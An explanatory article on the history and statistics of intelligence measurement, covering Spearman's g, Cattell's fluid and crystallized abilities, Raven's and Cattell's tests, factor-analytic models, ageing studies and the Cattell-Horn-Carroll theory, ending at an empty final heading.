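# Measuring Fluid and General Intelligence: Cattell's Theory of Abilities and Raven's Progressive Matrices

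## What do psychologists mean by general and fluid intelligence, and how does a test measure them?

The idea of general intelligence goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists still disagree about why. In 1943, Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability. Fluid ability, or fluid intelligence, is the ability to see relations and solve new problems that learned routines do not solve. Crystallized ability is the ability to use knowledge and skills acquired through learning and culture. The best-known test of fluid ability is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John C. Raven developed in the 1930s. Each puzzle shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from several options.

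### What an IQ of 115 means

A raw score on an intelligence test, such as 40 correct answers out of 60, means little until it is compared with other people's scores. Test publishers therefore give a new test to a norm group, a large sample meant to represent some population, usually people of the same age in the same country. They express every later score as a position relative to that group. On the usual IQ scale, the norm group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 15. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, and an IQ of 130 is two. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 84 percent of the norm group score below 115 and about 98 percent score below 130.

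The IQ scale has no zero point at which intelligence is absent, so someone with an IQ of 130 does not have 30 percent more intelligence than someone with an IQ of 100. A ten-year-old and an adult who both answer 40 questions correctly will get quite different IQs, because each is compared with a norm group of people their own age.

This does not settle what the test ranks people on, and asking experts to define intelligence has not helped much. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) recalled a symposium at which fourteen leading authorities described the nature of intelligence and almost all of them differed widely. By then the American Army had tested nearly two million men. Spearman left the word undefined and looked at how scores on different tasks correlate.

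### The positive manifold

Spearman's tasks in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) were partly school subjects and partly simple sensory judgements. He tested the 24 oldest children at a Berkshire village school, measuring how small a difference in pitch, brightness or weight each could detect. He compared the results with rankings of the children's cleverness in school and their common sense outside it (two of the oldest pupils ranked common sense). At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he used examination results in Classics, French, English and mathematics, along with a pitch test and a ranking for musical talent.

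He then computed correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation is 1 when people who stand high on one measure stand exactly as high on the other, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when high standing on one goes with low standing on the other. All fifteen correlations among the six measures at the preparatory school were positive. The lowest was .40, between pitch discrimination and music, and the highest was .83, between Classics and French. Scores on different ability tests almost always correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It is only a tendency, and the best musician at the school was, by Spearman's account, far from the top intellectually. But Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the pattern as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures.

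Spearman inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also draws on something specific to itself. He later called the shared part g and the specific parts s. He had little evidence for such a broad claim. He had tested 123 people in all, and his main correlation came from 22 boys. When he corrected for measurement error, his formula put the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination at 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in the other, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged these with a second set of estimates, got 1.00, and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. It is hard to believe such a precise result from a few dozen children. The positive correlations have held up much better than the claim that telling two tones apart is almost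 a pure measure of intelligence.

### Four tests and one factor

Spearman's method grew into factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that explain many correlations by a few unobserved variables, called factors. For example, if people who score high on one reasoning test also tend to score high on others, a reasoning factor may explain the pattern. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. A difficult analogies test might load .8 on g, and a test of copying symbols quickly might load .4.

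Suppose that four tests have loadings on g of .8, .7, .6 and .5, and that they share nothing else. Call them matrices, number series, vocabulary and digit recall. If scores on every test, on g and on the specific parts all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then a person's scores on matrices and vocabulary are

matrices = 0.8g + 0.6s₁

vocabulary = 0.6g + 0.8s₃

where s₁ and s₃ are the parts specific to each test. The weights on the specific parts follow from the loadings, since the squares in each line must add up to 1 (0.64 + 0.36). With scores on this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over people, of the product of their scores. Multiplying the two lines gives 0.48g² plus three terms that contain gs₁, gs₃ or s₁s₃. The specific parts have no correlation with g or with each other, so those three terms average to zero. The average of g² is 1, which leaves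 .48. In general, a single factor predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings:

| | Number series (.7) | Vocabulary (.6) | Digit recall (.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices (.8) | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Number series (.7) | | .42 | .35 |
| Vocabulary (.6) | | | .30 |

Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs. There are three ways to do it:

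- .56 × .30 = .168
- .48 × .35 = .168
- .40 × .42 = .168

The products are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings, and .8 × .7 × .6 × .5 is .168. Spearman called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, every tetrad difference should be zero, apart from sampling error. The four school subjects in his 1904 table come fairly close, with products of .53, .52 and .47.

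This condition is much stricter than the positive manifold. Suppose two verbal tests correlate .60 with each other, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates .30 with each spatial test. All six correlations are positive, but the three products are .36, .09 and .09. One factor cannot produce that pattern, because it would make the products equal. The two verbal tests must also have something in common that they don't share with the spatial tests, and vice versa.

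Real data sometimes fail the condition. In eight tests that the American Army had given to about a thousand men, Spearman found a median tetrad difference of .043, where chance alone should have produced about .009. He blamed the Army's data collection, because the scores came from nine camps that may have given and marked the tests differently. He may have been right, but he offered this explanation after the theory had failed the check, and a second factor would also have been a natural explanation.

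In practice, researchers know the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. In the example, the squared loading of the matrices test is .56 × .48 ÷ .42, which is .64, so the loading is the square root, .8. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance (the variation in scores across people) that is due to the factor, which is 64 percent for matrices but only 25 percent for digit recall. The average over the four tests is about 44 percent, which is within the range of 40 to 60 percent that Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, give as the usual share of variance due to g.

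The example also shows how a battery of tests can measure g better than any single test. When a person's four scores are added together, the specific parts partly cancel, because someone who does better at digit recall than their g predicts is no more likely to do so at vocabulary. The total correlates .87 with g, higher than the best single test. Spearman thought this was why early testers had succeeded with what he regarded as a jumble of tasks. He also concluded that two tests that correlate equally with g are equally good indicators of it, even if one looks silly. A puzzle made of dots and triangles could then indicate a person's standing on g as well as a test of logic could.

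### What g does and does not describe

The calculation above describes differences between people. A loading of .8 means that 64 percent of the variation in scores across a group goes with variation in g, not that 64 percent of a person's answer to a matrix puzzle comes from g. If everyone in the group had the same g, the factor would disappear from the analysis, though everyone could still reason.

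Whether abilities also rise and fall together within one person is therefore a separate question. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020). They had 101 young adults work on nine tasks on about 100 days over six months. The tasks covered perceptual speed, memory for events and lists, and working memory, which is the capacity to hold information in mind while operating on it. The researchers could then check whether each person's good days on one task were also good days on the others. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern of correlations varied from person to person. This does not rule out a shared mental capacity, since a capacity that hardly changes over six months could produce large differences between people and almost none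 between days. But it does mean that correlations across people cannot show how abilities are organised within any one person.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. One can accept that the regularity exists and still doubt that a single capacity causes it. A price index, for example, usefully summarises increases in the prices of food, rent and fuel but doesn't cause them. Conway and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that g may cause scores on different tests to correlate or may only be a result of their correlating. If g is one capacity, anything that damages it should lower performance on every test, most of all on the tests with the highest loadings, whereas if g is only a summary, damage to one narrow skill should lower the summary without affecting unrelated skills.

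Spearman wrote that g was in the first place a value or magnitude. He compared defining it to betting on a face-down card, where the player has picked out a definite card without knowing what it is. He also suggested that g measured a kind of mental energy, which the whole brain supplies to whatever task is at hand. Part of his evidence came from patients with various brain and mental disorders. They did worse than 33 healthy people on all the abilities tested, and the size of the deficit in each ability correlated .87 with how heavily that ability depended on g. This result is expected if g is a single capacity, but also if each test draws on many small processes and the tests with high g loadings draw on the most, because widespread damage would then lower scores on those tests most. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had proposed an explanation of this second kind in 1916, and correlations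 alone cannot show which is right.

### Finding relations and recalling what one knows

Spearman also had a view about which mental operations involve g, and his former student Raven built the matrices on it. Spearman distinguished eduction from reproduction. Eduction is drawing something new out of what is in front of a person. In one form, a person sees the relation between two given things, such as that seven is larger than five. In another, a person is given one thing and a relation and comes up with the second thing, as when someone with an ear for music hears a note and imagines the note a fifth higher. Reproduction is recalling what one has learned, such as the date of a battle or the meaning of a word.

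A matrix puzzle requires both forms of eduction and very little reproduction. Suppose the top row shows one dot, two dots and three dots, and the bottom row shows one square, two squares and a gap. The test-taker has to see the relation in the top row (each cell has one more dot than the last) and apply it to the two squares to get three. Apart from counting, school learning gives little direct help.

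According to Spearman, g enters into every eductive operation and is independent of the ability to retain what one has learned. The claim about retention is doubtful, at least for memory as tests usually measure it. When he and his collaborators tested 114 children of about twelve or thirteen, recalling the substance of a short story correlated .79 with g, the same as solving analogies did. Spearman could reply that remembering a story well also takes some understanding, and he did hold that poor recall can come from low g as well as from weak retention. But then ordinary memory tests don't measure retention alone, which makes it difficult to check whether retention is independent of g.

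Cattell's fluid and crystallized abilities resemble this pair but do not match it exactly. *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018) describes fluid ability as understanding how the parts of an abstract problem relate and using those relations to solve it. Completing a matrix is a standard example. Crystallized ability is the accumulated knowledge that a person brings to familiar problems, and the usual example is a vocabulary test. It is broader than reproduction because it includes learned methods as well as remembered facts.

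The same question can draw on either ability, depending on who answers it. John Horn, Cattell's student and later his collaborator, gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients. Some have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can write x + ½(100 − x) × 2 and get 100. A child who has not learned algebra may notice that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so they average one shoe each, as the one-legged patients do. Both solutions give the same answer, although the first relies mainly on crystallized ability and the second on fluid ability.

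### When a score can be trusted

A score is useful only if it is reasonably stable and reflects the intended ability. Reliability, which concerns stability, is the share of the variance in scores that is not random measurement error. If a vocabulary test has a reliability of .90, 10 percent of the variance in its scores comes from random errors such as lucky guesses and passing lapses of attention.

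Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended ability. A matrix test in very small print might give highly reliable scores and still measure eyesight as much as reasoning. Spearman discussed a real case from Columbia University, where students took a pitch discrimination test under conditions that made Clark Wissler, who reported the results, prefer to call it a memory test.

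Practice can undermine the validity of fluid ability tests, because a problem is no longer new once a person has practised it. Schmiedek and colleagues compared their working-memory tasks with the reasoning part of an established intelligence test before and after months of daily sessions. With measurement error removed, the correlations ranged from .82 to .96 before practice, depending on how fast the tasks ran, and from .50 to .68 afterwards.

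## What did Cattell propose, and has it held up?

In the early 1940s Cattell, a British-born psychologist working in the United States, wanted to measure general intelligence in adults regardless of their schooling. He reviewed 44 existing tests in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1943) and found few that suited ordinary adults. Most were meant for college students, according to Ghisletta and Lecerf. He also objected that the tests relied too much on verbal material. The vocabulary scores of two eighteen-year-olds from the same school may depend largely on how easily each of them learns, but those of a fifty-year-old farmer and a fifty-year-old lawyer also depend on what their work has required them to read.

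Cattell proposed that adults have two kinds of mental capacity. He defined fluid ability as "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments" (reprinted in Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*). "Fundaments" was Spearman's word for the things that a relation connects. Cattell thought that fluid ability involves the whole cortex, grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". People need fluid ability to form these habits, but no longer need insight to use them. For example, an accountant who once had to work out why a certain kind of entry is suspicious may now spot it at a glance.

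The theory kept Spearman's g but restricted it. Cattell argued that g in children is fluid ability, which is why their scores on different tests correlate. Adults' fluid ability has receded, so they perform best where they have crystallized ability. The same IQ could therefore reflect different abilities at ten and at fifty.

### Hebb's intelligence A and B

Cattell shares credit for much of this theory with the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who had tested patients in Montreal after surgeons removed parts of their brains to treat epilepsy. Standard tests often detected little damage. One man's IQ rose from 83 to 94 after an operation on both frontal lobes. Another man, who had lost part of his right temporal lobe, scored far above average on language tests and below average on non-verbal ones.

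Hebb concluded that adult test scores reflect two kinds of intelligence. Intelligence A is "direct intellectual power, by neural maturation", which peaks around the beginning of adolescence. Intelligence B consists of the lasting changes that A has made in how a person sees and approaches problems. Hebb compared B to a store of solutions. An adult with a brain injury could lose much of A and still use B to do well on familiar problems.

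Hebb and Cattell spoke at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in September 1941, and they had discussed the subject the evening before. Brown found the letters that followed. Cattell sent Hebb a draft about fluid and crystallized ability, describing it as a hypothesis developed partly from their talk. Hebb replied that it "duplicates my own, in other wording". By October Cattell had conceded that Hebb had explicitly stated about two-thirds of it, and Hebb helped edit the passage for publication. Brown concludes that the theory was Hebb's idea under new names and that psychologists should call it the Hebb-Cattell theory.

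The letters show that Hebb had the two-part division first, but his own account was more generous to Cattell than Brown's was. Hebb wrote that until he and Cattell talked, he had found no way to reconcile g with the clinical evidence and the effects of age. Horn later pointed out that Hebb's A was a physiological potential that no test of behaviour could measure. Cattell's theory, however, specified which kinds of test should reveal each ability, so factor analysis could be used to check it.

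### The Culture Fair Intelligence Test

To check his proposal, Cattell needed a measure of fluid ability that depended little on schooling. He had published a "culture-free" test in 1940. Its seven subtests used no words, and people learned how to do them from worked examples. When he and two colleagues compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, they judged this one the second most culture-free, behind an existing performance test.

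A version from 1949 became the Culture Fair Intelligence Test. Its easiest scale has eight subtests, including mazes and copying symbols. The two harder scales have four kinds of item:

- In series items, the test-taker chooses the drawing that comes next in a sequence.
- In classification items, one drawing differs from the rest.
- In matrices, a grid of figures has a missing cell.
- In conditions items (also called topology), a dot might lie inside a circle but outside a square, and the test-taker finds the option where a dot could be placed in the same way.

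Using several kinds of item, as Spearman did with his mix of tasks, makes the total score depend less on a special talent for any one kind, such as matrices. Adding more matrices would not reduce that dependence.

Cattell gave the test an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 24, so an IQ of 124 on it corresponds to 115 on the usual scale. Leaving out words does not make a test independent of culture, though it removes one obvious effect of schooling.

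Cattell advocated eugenics and racial segregation from the 1930s on, and Brown reports that Cattell used his theories and tests to support these views. In 1997 the American Psychological Foundation postponed giving him a lifetime achievement award after protests. Cattell then withdrew his name, saying critics had misinterpreted him.

### The critical experiment of 1963

For twenty years Cattell did little to test the theory. Then, in *Theory of Fluid and Crystallized Intelligence: A Critical Experiment* (1963), he analysed the scores of 277 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades, who would have been about twelve to fourteen. *12 cognitive variables from Cattell (1963)* (Revelle, 2021) lists the twelve ability tests. Eight of them, two each for verbal, spatial, reasoning and numerical ability, came from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had argued that intelligence consists of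 several primary abilities. The other four were the series, classification, matrices and topology subtests of Cattell's own test.

The outcome of such an analysis depends partly on a choice that the analyst makes, called rotation. Take two vocabulary tests and two puzzle tests. Each pair correlates .60, and each vocabulary test correlates .30 with each puzzle test. Two factors can account for these correlations in more than one way:

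| | General factor | Contrast factor | Knowledge factor | Puzzle factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vocabulary test | .67 | .39 | .77 | 0 |
| Each puzzle test | .67 | −.39 | 0 | .77 |

The first two columns describe a general factor and an uncorrelated second factor that separates the two kinds of test. Two vocabulary tests then correlate .67² + .39², which is .60, and a vocabulary test and a puzzle test correlate .67² − .39², which is .30. The last two columns describe a knowledge factor and a puzzle factor that correlate .50 with each other. Two tests of the same kind then correlate .77², which is .60, and two tests of different kinds correlate .77² × .50, which is .30. Both descriptions give the same correlations, so we cannot tell from the data which is right.

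Thurstone preferred descriptions in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. He called this simple structure, and Cattell adopted it. When factors correlate, an analyst can factor them in turn. If the knowledge and puzzle factors correlate .50 and depend equally on one higher factor, each has a loading of .71 on it, because .71 × .71 is .50. Cattell used this method to arrive at two broad factors. He identified one with the crystallized ability that traditional intelligence tests measure, and the other with the fluid ability that culture-fair tests measure.

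Four years later, the American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys challenged the experiment in the same journal with *Critique of Cattell's "Theory of Fluid and Crystallized Intelligence"* (1967). The list of tests alone gives grounds for doubt. All four culture-fair subtests came from one test, and their similar drawings and instructions could have made their scores correlate. A factor that appears only in them might reflect skill at Cattell's particular puzzles. To show that it is fluid ability, one would want to find it in reasoning tests that look quite different.

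### Horn and Cattell's larger set of factors

In *Refinement and Test of the Theory of Fluid and Crystallized General Intelligences* (1966), Horn and Cattell gave 297 people a broader range of tests. They grouped the tests into primary abilities like Thurstone's, then factored the correlations among those abilities. Horn (1966) reports in *Short Period Fluctuations in Intelligence* that their fluid factor combined four primary abilities: finding rules (induction), seeing relations between figures, seeing relations between word meanings, and remembering arbitrary pairings. This is better evidence than the 1963 result because the four abilities have little in common on the surface.

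The fluid factor therefore includes some verbal tests. Horn illustrated this with two analogies. In the first, the test-taker chooses what relates to a spoon as the floor relates to a broom, from fork, table, soup and dish. In the second, the test-taker chooses what relates to Aeschylus as Galen relates to Hippocrates, from Greece, Euripides, Pericles and Plato. Horn thought the two were about equally hard for someone who knows all the names. Both require reasoning, but the second also draws on crystallized ability, because the test-taker must have learned that Hippocrates and Galen were physicians and that Aeschylus and Euripides wrote tragedies.

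Horn also rejected the idea that fluid ability is inborn and crystallized ability learned. He wrote that heredity, illness and injury affect both, though he expected brain injuries to have a larger immediate effect on fluid ability.

Two factors were not enough to explain the 1966 correlations. Horn and Cattell also found broad factors for speed, fluency, carefulness and visualization. Visualization, which psychologists now call visual processing, is the ability to perceive, imagine and transform shapes and spatial layouts. It was the hardest to separate from fluid ability, because many of the same tests defined both. Horn wrote that it took "careful rotation" to separate them cleanly. As the vocabulary and puzzle example showed, rotation is a choice among descriptions that fit equally well, so the boundary between fluid ability and visual processing is less certain than the one between fluid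 ability and knowledge.

Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, analysed the old correlations again with newer methods, leaving out the personality measures that Horn and Cattell had included. To decide how many factors to keep, he used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size. It suggested four factors, perhaps five. He then extracted one factor, two factors and so on, to see how the solution changed:

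- With one factor, the reasoning tests had high loadings and the speeded tests lower ones.
- With two, the result looked like Cattell's original division into fluid and crystallized ability.
- With three, a speed factor joined them.
- With four, the fluid factor split into reasoning and visual processing.
- With five, the speed factor split into speed on simple tasks and fluency in retrieving things from memory.

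Schneider was pleased at how closely the reanalysis matches the modern Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy of abilities. It shows that outdated methods did not produce the 1966 structure, but it uses data from the same 297 people, so it can't replace a test on a new sample. The original fluid factor was also broader than the one psychologists use now, because it included visual processing until more factors were extracted and the two separated.

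### Capacities, powers and skills

Cattell brought these results together in *Abilities: Their Structure, Growth, and Action* (1971). Its triadic theory sorts abilities into three kinds. General capacities, such as fluid ability and speed, limit performance on all kinds of tasks. Provincial powers, such as visual and auditory processing, depend on the parts of the brain that handle a particular sense or movement. Agencies are skills, such as doing arithmetic or using words well, that people acquire by applying their capacities and powers to what their culture teaches.

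In this scheme, crystallized ability is a broad pattern among acquired skills, not a separate general capacity of the brain. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate because children who learn easily tend to pick up both, and schools teach both to the same children.

In Cattell's investment theory, children develop crystallized ability by investing fluid ability in learning. How much they gain also depends on time spent learning, interest and memory. A quick child who never reads may end up knowing less than a slower child who reads every evening.

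Investment also explains why people with high fluid ability tend to have high crystallized ability. People's current knowledge is the product of their fluid ability in earlier years, and those who had more fluid ability then usually have more now. Cattell therefore placed a third level above the two broad factors and called it historical fluid ability. He thought this top factor largely reflected past fluid ability and need not be a general intelligence at work today.

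### How the two abilities change with age

If Cattell was right, knowledge should last long after fluid ability has begun to decline. Some of the early evidence fits this. Harold Jones and Herbert Conrad gave the American Army's tests to 1,191 people aged 10 to 60. According to *Cognition in Healthy Aging*, age differences were small for general information and for synonyms and antonyms, and larger for number series and verbal analogies. Horn and Cattell found that younger adults did better on the abilities that define fluid ability, and older adults on those that define crystallized ability. They found no significant age differences on abilities that could draw on either.

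The best recent figures come from the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used individual IQ test. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) compared 1,660 Americans aged 20 to 90, using data the publisher collected in 2023 and early 2024. They scored everyone against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. Because older Americans have had less schooling on average, the researchers also weighted each age group to match the education of 25-to-34-year-olds. If 40 percent of that group were graduates but only 20 percent of an older group were, each older graduate would count double.

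Fluid reasoning was highest in the youngest group, aged 20 to 24. Verbal comprehension, which measures crystallized ability, was highest at 45 to 54 and stayed fairly stable until the early seventies. It was at least half a standard deviation below its peak only in the oldest group, aged 85 to 90. Processing speed was more than a standard deviation below its peak by the mid-sixties.

These results support the difference Cattell predicted, but not every detail of his theory. He put the peak of fluid ability in adolescence, and a sample that starts at age 20 cannot show whether it comes that early. Crystallized ability also declines in very old age. The test gives separate scores for fluid reasoning and visual-spatial ability, but the two declined in very similar ways, and they had also been hard to separate in 1966.

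This kind of study compares people from different generations, and someone born in 1945 had a different childhood from someone born in 2000. Weighting by education corrects for the length of schooling but not for its quality or anything else that changed between generations. Winter and colleagues point out that researchers have found similar declines by testing new samples from the same birth years decades apart, so generational differences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

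Speed is a harder problem, since most tests of fluid ability have time limits and people slow down with age. In 1936 Irving Lorge gave eleven tests to 142 adults, and Ghisletta and Lecerf report that he found steeper age differences on the timed ones. Much of the older evidence also comes from the verbal and performance IQs of earlier Wechsler tests. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes these IQs as crude mixtures, and performance IQ combined reasoning with speed and visual-spatial processing. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that researchers on ageing still often use "fluid" for speed and memory too. A steep decline in a fluid score may therefore partly reflect a decline in abilities other than reasoning.

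### Does fluid ability turn into knowledge?

Investment theory is harder to test than the age curves. Fluid and crystallized ability correlate, but they would also correlate if each helped the other grow, or if good schools or good health improved both. A better test measures the same children twice. If the theory is right, among children who start with equal knowledge, those with higher fluid ability should learn more.

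Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, ran such a test with 341 German students at the beginning and end of a school year. The students were in grades 7 to 9 at schools of the highest academic track, and almost half were in classes for the gifted. They took a 64-question test of factual knowledge and five figural reasoning tasks. They also rated statements such as "Thinking is fun for me", which measure need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. In simplified form, the model was

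change in knowledge = a + b₁(knowledge) + b₂(fluid ability) + b₃(need for cognition) + b₄(fluid ability × need for cognition) + error

where everything on the right except the error is from the start of the year. Investment theory predicts that b₂ and b₃ are positive. If ability counts for more in students who enjoy thinking, b₄ is positive too.

The estimates for fluid ability, need for cognition, and their product did not differ significantly from zero. The first two were positive but too uncertain to support the theory, and the third was negative. Students who began with less knowledge gained more. They may have caught up, or some may just have scored unusually low by chance the first time.

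A year may have been too short. After correction for measurement error, knowledge at the start of the year correlated .92 with knowledge at the end, so the starting scores accounted for about 85 percent of the later differences, leaving little for fluid ability to predict. The year was also 2020–21, when the pandemic closed German schools for long periods, so it was almost certainly not a typical year for turning ability into knowledge. But Cattell had written that for growing children the most recent year matters most, so by his account a one-year study is a reasonable test.

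Scherrer and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier studies that followed young people over time. Most of those that tested whether fluid ability predicts gains in knowledge found that it did, often over two years or more, but one found the opposite. The new study also found a pattern that Cattell's theory does not emphasise. Students who enjoyed thinking at the start gained more fluid ability over the year, and students with more fluid ability came to enjoy thinking more.

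A larger dataset gives some support to the idea that ability and interest multiply. Ganzach (2021), in *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, listed twelve earlier tests of this interaction. Five were positive, four showed no significant effect and three were negative. He then analysed data from more than 11,000 young Americans who had taken a military aptitude battery in 1980. He used parents' education, educational ambitions and sex as rough indicators of interest, and checked whether each changed the relation between fluid ability and eight kinds of knowledge or skill. Of the 24 interactions, 14 were significant, all in the direction he had predicted.

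Many of the effects were small. For arithmetic reasoning, people one standard deviation higher in fluid ability scored .63 standard deviations higher, and four more years of parental education would raise that difference to only about .68. The battery had no real test of fluid ability, so Ganzach used two speed tests, one of which was simple arithmetic. Since everyone took all the tests at about the same time, the data cannot show that ability came before knowledge.

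Other attempts to establish the order have also given conflicting results. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes work in which preschoolers' executive function (roughly, the control of attention and action) predicted their later vocabulary, but vocabulary did not predict later executive function. It also describes work that found no such effect or only the reverse. One rival explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow.

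Repeated testing does not always settle the matter either. In early 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that associative learning and fluid ability reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren tested three times. Later that year, the reanalysis *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* found the evidence too weak to support that conclusion.

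## Is there a single general ability above the broad ones?

When researchers factor the correlations among broad abilities, they usually find one more factor above them, which psychologists identify with Spearman's g. Cattell thought this factor largely reflected people's past fluid ability, while Horn did not think it reflected any ability.

### Horn, Carroll and a shared name

Horn and Cattell extended their theory to eight broad abilities, including visual processing, processing speed and quantitative knowledge. Horn put no general ability (g) above them. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports that Horn saw g as a statistical abstraction with no corresponding mechanism in the brain. Horn also argued that g depends on the choice of tests. A battery of mostly language tests would give a general factor close to verbal ability, and one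 of mostly spatial puzzles would give a factor close to visual processing.

That second argument is weaker for batteries that cover many abilities. *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence* (Johnson and Gottesman, 2006) cites a comparison of three well-known batteries whose general factors did not vary as Horn had expected. But this doesn't answer his first argument, because the general factors could agree without a single underlying cause, just as two broad price indexes will agree closely even if no single cause drives all the prices.

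The American psychologist John Carroll, by contrast, placed g above the broad abilities. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), he reanalysed more than 460 data sets, many of them decades old, and sorted the resulting factors into three levels, or strata. Narrow abilities, such as memory span or finding rules, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid ability (Gf), crystallized ability (Gc) and visual processing (Gv), are in the middle, and g is at the top. Carroll suspected that g had a biological basis that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information, but he was less certain than many who cite him. McGrew quotes him asking, after the book came out, whether g might be "merely a mathematical artifact".

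Most of Carroll's data sets provide little evidence about the upper levels. Major (2013), in *Cognitive abilities, personality and interests*, points out that all but two had three or fewer broad factors. Almost nobody had given the same people good tests of all the broad abilities, so Carroll had to assemble his list from many studies. A study with only reasoning and vocabulary tests, for example, can't show whether memory is a separate ability.

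In 1999 Richard Woodcock, who was developing a new edition of his intelligence test, persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a joint name for their theories. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory now has about ten broad abilities, several more that are tentative, and usually g above them. McGrew, who worked with both men, says that neither meant the name to imply that they agreed about g. Both were soon unhappy with how people were using it. McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

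### How much of a score does g explain?

Suppose a matrix test has a loading of .8 on Gf, and Gf has a loading of .9 on g. In a higher-order model, g affects the test only through Gf, so the test's loading on g is .8 × .9, or .72. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of the test's variance:

- g explains .72², which is 52 percent.
- Gf apart from g explains .8² × (1 − .9²), which is 12 percent.
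- The remaining 36 percent comes from whatever is peculiar to this test and from random error.

Fluid ability therefore accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the score, which partly supports psychologists who interpret the score as fluid ability. But most of that variance is due to g, and only 12 percent is specific to fluid ability.

For a weaker reasoning test, with a loading of .6 on Gf, the same calculation shows that g explains 29 percent of the variance and Gf apart from g explains 7 percent. Both percentages are lower than before, but their ratio is still about 4.3 to 1. In a higher-order model, this ratio is the same for every test that depends only on Gf, because g can affect those tests only through Gf.

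A bifactor model drops this restriction. Each test has one loading on g and another on a group factor, such as the part of Gf that is unrelated to g. In the weaker test, g could then explain 20 percent of the variance and the group factor 16 percent. If some reasoning tests depend on g more than others, a bifactor model, unlike a higher-order model, can describe that.

The extra freedom of a bifactor model lets it fit chance patterns in one sample that will not appear in the next, which is called overfitting. *Modeling General and Specific Abilities* describes simulations that suggest a built-in statistical bias in favour of bifactor models. A slightly better fit for the bifactor model is therefore weak evidence that g acts directly on every test.

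### Are fluid ability and g the same?

If the loading of Gf on g in the example above were 1, the 12 percent would fall to zero, and fluid ability and g would be the same factor. The Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson argued in 1984 that they are the same, after analysing 16 tests taken by about 1,000 sixth-graders. Several later studies also found the two factors statistically indistinguishable.

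Spearman's and Cattell's theories give some reason to expect that g and fluid ability are the same. Spearman defined g in terms of seeing relations, and Cattell defined fluid ability in much the same way. If Cattell was right that people invest fluid ability in everything they learn, fluid ability should be what all their other abilities have in common.

Major notes, however, that models in which g and Gf coincide often produce impossible estimates. A loading of 1.02, for example, would mean that g explains 104 percent of the variance in Gf, leaving −4 percent unexplained. An estimate can land slightly above 1 by chance when the true value is 1 or just below it, but it can also be a sign that the model is wrong. Spearman's corrected correlations could also exceed 1.

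The result also depends on who takes the tests. Kvist and Gustafsson (2008) gave 17 tests to native Swedes, European immigrants and non-European immigrants. Within each group the loading of Gf on g was close to 1, but when they pooled the groups it fell to .83, probably because the groups had unequal opportunities to learn what the Swedish knowledge tests covered. In the pooled sample, that inequality made scores on the knowledge tests correlate in a way that had little to do with reasoning, so g matched Gf less closely. Kvist and Gustafsson took this pattern as support for investment theory. The pattern also makes it hard to claim that Gf and g are the same in every population.

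A Gf factor based on verbal, numerical and figural reasoning tests will probably be closer to g than one based only on matrices and similar puzzles, because combining different kinds of material reduces the influence of skills specific to figures.

Kaufman and Kaufman (2006), in a commentary published alongside Johnson and Gottesman's, raise a different objection. They argue that Gf and g must be different in adults because fluid and crystallized ability change so differently over adult life. They add that Gf does not appear as a separate factor in children until about age six or seven. The ageing argument is reasonable but not decisive, because Gustafsson's claim concerns differences among people at one time. A seventy-year-old can have lost fluid ability since youth and still rank high among people of seventy on both Gf and g.

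*More than just 1 g* (2026) discusses the apparent paradox that Gf is the broad factor closest to g, yet tests of knowledge often have the highest g loadings. The higher-order model allows both. If a vocabulary test loads .90 on Gc and Gc loads .85 on g, the test loads .77 on g. A matrix test that loads .70 on Gf loads only .70 on g, even if Gf and g are identical.

### Sorting abilities by content

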